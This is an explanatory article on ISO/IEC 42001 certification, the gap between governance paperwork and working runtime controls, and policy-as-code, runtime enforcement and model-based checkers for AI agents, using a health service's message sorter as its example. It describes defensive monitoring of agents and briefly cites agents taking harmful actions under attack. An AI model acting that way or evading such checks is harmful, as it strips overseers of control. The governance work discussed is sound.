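Auditors need at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Team leaders normally need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025 they can count information security audits instead. The certification body is not allowed to advise its client on solutions, so an auditor can point out that the form switched too late on Monday but cannot recommend a threshold of 14.

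The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the organisation to label its products, processes or services as certified. Product certification comes under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a product scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating tests.

The sorter may be outside the scope of the certificate, or the organisation may have justified leaving out the relevant controls. Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the service has records of 50 switches and five were late. An auditor who reads five records at random has only a 42% chance of finding a late one. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, then look separately for test results on the product itself.

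### Is it only paperwork?

Critics object that this system rewards organisations for writing things down. Koch accepts part of the criticism, noting that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its AI agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. The incentives make this worse, because auditors can easily spot a missing document but can't tell from the paperwork whether a fallback would work.

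In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, a written argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. They produced the documents without using them to look for what could go wrong.

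Technical safeguards can stop working if nobody maintains them, because nurses leave, passwords expire and patient numbers grow. If each of the nine links independently has a 5% chance of going out of date in a year, the chance that the whole chain is still sound at the end of the year is 0.95⁹, or 63%. A thorough review every three months keeps that chance from falling below about 89%. On that Monday morning the software followed its rule exactly, and the service discovered that the rule was wrong only because it kept a log and someone had the job of reading it.

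Each side has a point, but about a different kind of document. A policy that promises "robust and resilient AI" protects nobody, because it cannot turn out to be false. An organisation should spend most of its effort on records such as those from drills, which can show failures for managers to correct. Comparing incident rates at certified and uncertified organisations would help to settle the dispute, but ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, which has left little time for such a comparison.

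### An assessor's questions

An assessor can tell the two kinds of record apart by asking for particular events, numbers and names:

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the next message if the model stops now? | "Our supplier guarantees 99.9% availability." | A demonstration on a copy of the system |
| When did you last roll back to an earlier version? | "We have a rollback plan", which nobody has ever exercised | The date, the time it took and the number of labels that differed |
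| Who decides to switch, and who does it when that person is away? | "The AI governance committee." | Two names, and a rota that shows one of them on duty today |
| Why is the threshold 17? | "That was the default setting." | The calculation, with its assumption about arrivals |
| What happened the last time the alarm sounded? | "It has never gone off." | A log entry, and what staff did next |
| Which model version labelled this message? | "The latest one." | An exact version name and the test results for it |
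| What did you change after your last review? | "The review found no issues." | An old limit, a new limit and the repeated test |

A promise of 99.9% availability over a year is weaker than it sounds, because it allows almost nine hours of outage, all of which could fall during the service's opening hours. An alarm that has never sounded may mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the alarm is disconnected, and only a test can show which.

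The assessor should choose the evidence, because the health service would probably pick a drill that went well. An assessor who selects a message at random from last month can follow it from arrival to opening and check whether the log, version and owner match the table.

### Ways to keep the links up to date

Engineers maintain such a chain in three main ways. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 is similar. A *requirement-tracing tool* is a database that links each requirement to its code, tests and results, and flags the linked items when one of them changes. A *machine-readable policy* is a rule written in a form that software can enforce.

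They would have performed differently in the cases above:

| Method | Monday's surge in messages | An unannounced model update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Lists "no more than 100 messages an hour" as an assumption, which someone has to compare with the log | Shows which evidence came from the old model, but raises no alarm |
| Requirement-tracing tool | Gives no warning, because no requirement has changed | Flags the tests to repeat, once someone enters the new version |
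| Machine-readable policy | Enforces the threshold of 17 exactly, and too late | Rejects labels from the new version at once, if its name has changed |

A small health service could manage with a spreadsheet of the nine links, with an extra column for assumptions, and software that enforces the version check and time limits. A full safety case takes far more work and makes more sense for a product that many clinics will use or a system that could injure someone within seconds.

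### Policies that software can enforce

Researchers have worked on machine-readable policies mainly for AI agents. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) calls the approach *policy-as-code*, which means writing rules that people can version and test like a program and that a computer can enforce.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file to accompany each deployed agent. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. For the sorter, a rule could allow a message to leave the nurse queue only if its label is valid and comes from the tested version. Exceptions need an approver, a reason and an expiry date. Other parts of the file link its contents to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act.

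A separate program checks the file for gaps, such as logs that the organisation would delete before the next review. It can confirm that a file is complete and consistent, but not that its limits are sensible, so a file could pass even if someone typed 30 hours instead of 30 minutes. Mavračić's examples for finance, healthcare and defence show that the format can hold such rules, but not that it makes agents safer.

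Other systems enforce rules when an agent tries to act. *Omega*, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), can limit which services an agent contacts, which functions it calls and which values it passes to them. It records its decisions in a log designed to reveal tampering. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes an addition to existing policy engines. This addition checks the evidence for an action and can refer a case to a person or replay past decisions. These features suit the appointment agent, which should not cancel an appointment without a receptionist's approval.

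Turning written policy into such rules is a task in itself, and some researchers give it to a language model. In *VIGIL* (2026), the model may use only the terms in its inputs, which include the policy and the actions in a record of the agent's behaviour. It must mark a rule "Unsupported" if it cannot tie the rule to them. "Never move a message that a nurse has opened" should translate easily, because it forbids one recognisable event. In the notation of temporal logic, VIGIL writes a ban on an event *ψ* as:

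□¬*ψ*

The box means "always" and ¬ means "not". "Give urgent messages suitable priority" would probably be marked unsupported, because nothing in the record shows what priority is suitable. The health service can use this result to see which duties still need a person.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) also starts from written documents, but turns the rules into prompts for a model that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. Each rule links to its source, which helps an auditor trace it. Kholkar and Ahuja report that the system reduced the risk from manipulative inputs, blocked requests outside the agent's purpose and limited toxic output. They did not set out to measure whether a fallback takes over in time. This method can handle vaguer rules than exact code, but the checking model can make the same kinds of errors as any other model.

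No experiment has tested Koch's method, but Koch collects results from other studies. In one, checking each step cut an agent's harmful actions under attack by 65% on average, and the agent completed about 10% more of its harmless tasks. In another, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better, but a health service should not assume that such checks will catch everything.

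Most of these rules also fail to catch unopened messages, an important gap for the message sorter. Koch places runtime checks where the agent's software is about to act, so a check runs only when there is an action to examine, and an unopened message involves none. A Policy Card can list "open every message within 30 minutes" as an obligation, but a separate program still has to track the time. For the health service, that program is the unread-message alarm.
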